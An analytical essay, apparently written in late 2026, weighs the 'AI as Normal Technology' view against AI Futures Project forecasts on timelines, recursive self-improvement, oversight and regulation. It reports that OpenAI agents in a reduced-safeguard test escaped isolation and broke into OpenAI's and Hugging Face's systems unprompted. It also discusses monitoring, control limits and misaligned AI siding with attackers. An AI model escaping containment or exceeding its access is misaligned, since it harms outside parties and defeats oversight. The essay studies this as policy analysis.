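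| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: around 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |
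| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The April 2026 figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, the change over the past year is larger than the difference between the dates. The method also changed in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) stopped relying on the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish and gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

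METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the November change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster, which put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They couldn't confidently say why the model had been wrong.

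That is a good reason to treat the new dates with caution. When the group adjusts its main model to match METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows down. Readers can start checking them soon, since 2027 is only weeks away.

### From faster research to superintelligence

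In September 2026, before METR published, Narayanan argued that people were reading too much into Anthropic's data on automation. The company had released a chart showing how much of its research and development work AI did at each of several levels of automation. Writing on Substack as aisnakeoil, Narayanan set out a chain in which no step implies the next:

- task delegation, in which people hand a task to AI
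- task automation, in which AI does it without them
- process automation, which covers the whole process and not just the separate tasks
- faster progress
- recursive self-improvement
- an intelligence explosion

Level 4 in Anthropic's chart was rising towards 100%, but Level 5, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. He expects no sudden change when Level 4 reaches 100%. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, and they ship somewhat faster but still need engineers. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the same chart and estimated that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in late 2027.

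If METR is right, Anthropic has sped up its progress without automating the whole process. Narayanan is then correct that the steps can happen separately, but this also means that a company can get the benefits of a later step before completing an earlier one. Readers of his comparison with ordinary software teams would have expected a smaller effect.

In his keynote, Narayanan separates four ideas that people often conflate: RSI, humanlike AI, AI that can do most economically valuable work, and superintelligence. He thinks a company could achieve RSI in the lab, but the term might mean very different things. At one extreme, a program tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have used such programs for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who work on AI. Narayanan expects near-term RSI to make models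 faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those improvements. He says AI that can do most economically valuable work arguably exists already but will take decades to spread.

The two sides disagree more deeply about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale and that many tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too quickly. They think people are already close to the limit on a surprising number of tasks, and that people become more capable by using AI as a tool.

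The AI Futures Project replies that a scale can be clear at the ends even if it is unclear in the middle. It may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. The group accepts that some tasks have limits but sees no reason why those limits would be at the human level.

Kokotajlo's team has the better argument on definitions. Narayanan's point that a cure for cancer would still need clinical trials is stronger, but trials would only limit how quickly a superintelligence could help patients. They wouldn't stop a company from building one. People working with AI will outperform AI alone only as long as they contribute something the AI lacks.

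### Creativity and the new mathematics

Narayanan thinks people still contribute creativity. His hypothesis is that humans build ideas from a small stock of reusable parts and improve those parts while they work on a problem, which today's AI can't do. His Princeton team helps lead CRUX, a project that tests agents on open-ended research. Each agent gets a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that researchers have solved without yet publishing the answer, so the agent can't look it up. Those researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, judge its work. Narayanan reported in September that the agents were limited in creativity and judgement, but that AI might overcome these limitations in the near future. The judges may also favour solutions that resemble their own.

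In their joint article, Kapoor and colleagues expected that AI would still not be making new scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. Recent results in mathematics make that forecast look far too cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, OpenAI's AI settled how fast large matrices can be multiplied, and Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

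The AI's independence has varied from one result to another. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, guided the approach until, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who posted a faster way to find the shortest network connecting a set of points, said AI had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

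Narayanan can reply that he expects AI to do well at these tasks because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. That makes it easier to train AI on mathematics, but a proof checker doesn't supply the idea for a new construction. The results therefore count against his July claim that language models are nowhere near great feats of creativity. They are much weaker evidence about biology, where a discovery may take years of experiments.

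AI research falls somewhere in between. A company can measure whether a new training method improves a score, but each test uses scarce computing power, and someone has to decide whether the score measures anything important. The mathematical results make it more likely that AI can come up with ideas, but they don't show whether it can judge which scores matter, which CRUX is meant to test.

### Forecasting and persuasion

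Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting or at persuasion. They base these on their view that people are already near the limit at many tasks. In forecasting, the trained humans include teams with simple automated tools. Kokotajlo's team thinks forecasting was a shrewd choice because there may be little room to improve, but notes that new forecasters have repeatedly beaten the previous best. Someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were at the limit, but Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better.

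Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human skill includes what people can do with AI, which makes their predictions much harder to disprove. If a team of forecasters may consult the best model available, AI can beat the team only if the forecasters make the model's answers worse. The original wording was a fairer test because it mentioned only simple tools, and nobody would call a frontier model a simple tool.

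Under that wording, the forecasting prediction still held in late 2025 but looked fragile. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters still outperformed the best models that October, but the institute projected from the trend that AI would catch up in about November 2026. Many of the test's questions concern economic data and other topics outside geopolitics.

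Evidence against the prediction about persuasion came earlier. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in an online quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who earned bonuses for success, tried to sway them. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, even when arguing for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. The human persuaders weren't trained and the sums were small, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already an old model by 2026.

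## Secrecy, oversight and who would decide

Slow diffusion does little to restrain a company that uses AI on its own research, so the normal technology view's safety argument depends on whether outsiders can still constrain that company. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that society keeps leverage because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Anyone who wants to sell an AI system has to win customers, satisfy regulators and survive lawsuits.

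Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. Waymo expanded cautiously and now leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Regulators mostly set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke licences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. It is much harder to trace a social harm to a news feed than a crash to a car, so companies neglected safety and regulators acted slowly.

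Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep capable systems from becoming powerful ones. Those who worry about superintelligence doubt this, so they focus on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off long before anyone considered letting it run a factory. Auditors can also check systems before and during use, monitoring can alert people to odd behaviour, and operators can limit each system's access to what its job requires.

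### Resilience and concentrated power

The essay's policy proposals follow from this. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building expertise in government, funding research on risks and requiring transparency from developers
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
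- promoting competition, including through open models that anyone can download, and dividing regulation among several agencies

"AI as Normal Technology" expects the first three groups of policies to help however AI turns out. It acknowledges that promoting competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so it recommends that governments proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

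Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because they think it would fail. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. They also think it would concentrate power. If a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could leave thousands of products vulnerable, and only those companies' staff could study the most capable systems closely. They concede that a big enough company might "take down civilization with it" before it lost business for its carelessness. They call this concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents.

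The AI Futures Project calls this a straw man. It wants international treaties and rules for large companies, with room for open source. It also doubts that spreading AI widely makes governments better at responding to shocks. A government that wanted to cut off terrorists' money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. That is true, but a government can also abuse a system with few points of control. The small committee that directs the superintelligence in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

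### When the company is its own customer

Unlike Cruise, which needed passengers and a licence, a company that uses a model only for its own research needs neither, so most of the checks in the essay don't apply to it.

OpenAI already uses AI agents extensively in its research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and agents do very little of the high-level planning.

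In July 2026, OpenAI's internal testing harmed an outside company. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when its agents escaped their isolation. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents broke into its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, according to its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

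This is strong evidence that risk can arise before release. It also weakens the idea that systems prove themselves in low-stakes settings first, because an isolated test is supposed to be a low-stakes setting. But OpenAI responded much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. On 20 July it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI made these decisions itself and published a detailed account on 6 September.

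According to the same account, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, and the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A regulation that covers one dangerous model may therefore do little to slow the company as a whole.

### The AI Futures Project's objections

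The AI Futures Project agrees that oversight and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would hold against something far more capable. It compares them to good passwords, which keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service such as Mossad. Intelligence agencies also have to make sure their own staff are loyal, and alignment would be the equivalent for AI. If the AI systems guarding a network are misaligned too, they might side with the attacker.

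Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders have advantages over AI that they lack over a foreign spy, such as being able to examine its internal workings. Defenders would also withhold the power a system needs to cause a catastrophe. This reply works only if people can understand what they find inside the system and competition doesn't lead them to hand over that power anyway.

The two sides also argue about whether catastrophic misalignment belongs in a separate category of "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nuclear war, whose probability research is unlikely to settle. The AI Futures Project says the difference is only one of degree, since forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also points out that some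 people dismissed the threat of a COVID pandemic in early 2020 because it rested on unproven assumptions.

The distinction looks shaky. But Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument for caution about policy, which is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, which requires evidence about the most advanced models. Much of that evidence is inside the companies that build them.

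Another objection is that even a distant crisis deserves preparation. The essay compares AI with industrialisation and electrification, and the AI Futures Project guesses from this that Narayanan and Kapoor think superhuman AI might be 50 to 100 years away. The group says waiting could be a mistake even then, as it was with antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that early plans may target the wrong danger, while resilience helps in the meantime. In practice, the two sides would disagree mainly about preparation that restricts AI development.

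Narayanan and Kapoor have the least to say about military demand. In summer 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which *AI 2027* hadn't expected until late 2026. The armed forces depend on civilian models, so the AI Futures Project expects military needs to discourage the government from restraining the companies. "AI as Normal Technology" comes closest to a reply when it argues that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because accidents at power stations mostly hurt the country that built them. This supports its case on civilian uses of AI but doesn't answer the objection about military uses.

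### What both sides want

In their joint article of November 2025, Kapoor and colleagues agreed on six points of policy:

- Alignment remains unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the last or only defence.
- Today's AI must not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and technology companies.
- Companies should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
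- Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it.
- A secret intelligence explosion, or anything like it, would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, so governments should watch for one.

They want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, the rules companies try to instil in their models, alignment and control methods, and safety incidents.

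Narayanan and Kapoor make a real concession on secrecy. Their essay had treated the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant to AI's impacts, but rapid progress inside a company can be dangerous only if something important happens before the public gets the model. Kokotajlo's team accepts that ordinary deployment teaches society about AI, and that methods other than alignment can control weaker systems.

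Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Kokotajlo's team about how important alignment will be once AI becomes stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it one helpful safeguard among several. Kokotajlo's team considers alignment essential for strong AGI, because they expect the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman. This disagreement stems from the dispute over whether people using AI as a tool can keep up with AI working alone.

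### How the position changed in 2026

In May, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) what would follow if the essay were wrong. He praised it as one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI and thought the economic evidence so far fitted it. But he was more worried about the risks, and thought they could justify "extraordinary" rules against selling dangerous products.

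Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but haven't yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people or companies not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

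The more of these marks a policy has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse. But they think restrictions would delay attackers by only a few months, because open models are close behind the best closed ones. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable bottleneck.

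"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. When the paper was published, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

Their three marks count less against rules for automated research inside a company. Such rules would still be precautionary, but they would restrict the company creating the risk, and Congress could pass them in the normal way.

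Narayanan moved towards such rules in September. Writing on Substack as aisnakeoil, he argued that people needn't check every task if they can oversee the process at enough points. Because full RSI could remove those points, he called this kind of closed loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds, which apply rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Regulating a closed research loop would go well beyond the approach he and Kapoor had approved of in 2025, in which regulators concentrate on how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency.

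Enforcing the rule may be harder than he suggests. Training compute can be measured, but an inspector would have to judge whether the people in a research process still make real decisions. The original essay warned that someone who has to approve everything can become a rubber stamp. A company could keep such a person and say its loop was still open, so the rule would probably need inspectors with access to the company's daily work.

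OpenAI has endorsed part of the idea. In its *Research acceleration* post, it said that any decision to pursue rapid RSI must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Two weeks later, it repeated the commitment in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and Narayanan welcomed it. Yet OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

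OpenAI wrote in its blueprint for a federal framework that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and in its policy agenda it asked Congress to make the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation give priority to monitoring progress towards RSI. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and admitted that the leading companies currently "largely set their own rules". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These are significant public commitments, but OpenAI's commitment to democratic choice means little until somebody outside the company can refuse it permission.

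Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### Who knew in 2026, and when

The table covers four cases from the second half of 2026.

| Case | Who knew before the public | Who decided | When the public learned |
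|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research at Anthropic | Anthropic's staff, then METR | Anthropic chose what to redact | A cautious statement in August; METR's estimate on 5 November |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI cancelled the planned October release | 28 September, from press reports |
| Federal inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI | The Federal Trade Commission and the companies | The commission, using its existing powers | Mid-October, after a start in the summer |
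| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI, then the US government | The two companies withheld their methods | 5 December, without the names of the algorithms |

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

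METR's terms allowed it to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's assessment of research speed because the information could accelerate other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and anyone worried about a race should take it seriously, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

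Outside evaluators have since gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators can examine models before release, and the British agreement in *AI 2027* failed because it didn't provide for that. But the evaluators can't stop a project, and their access depends on the company's consent.

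Release can be a real checkpoint. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). But OpenAI set the standards and ran the tests, and cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally.

Courts and regulators can also scrutinize these companies. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that existing institutions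 have power over AI companies, but those institutions may act too slowly in a fast takeoff. California sued four months after the attack, while in *AI 2027* OpenBrain's research multiplier goes from 10 to 50 in three months.

New legislation might not close that gap. Under a bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The model's developer would hold much of the evidence for such a case.

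The cryptography case comes closest to the pattern of secrecy in *AI 2027*. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, as they explained in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

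The companies had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods would have helped attackers before defenders could respond. The response also fits the essay's case for resilience, because organisations can already switch to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which the weaknesses don't affect. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Still, models that no customer had used produced a discovery important enough for governments to act on, and two companies chose whom to tell first. Outsiders can't yet judge those choices because the companies haven't named the algorithms.
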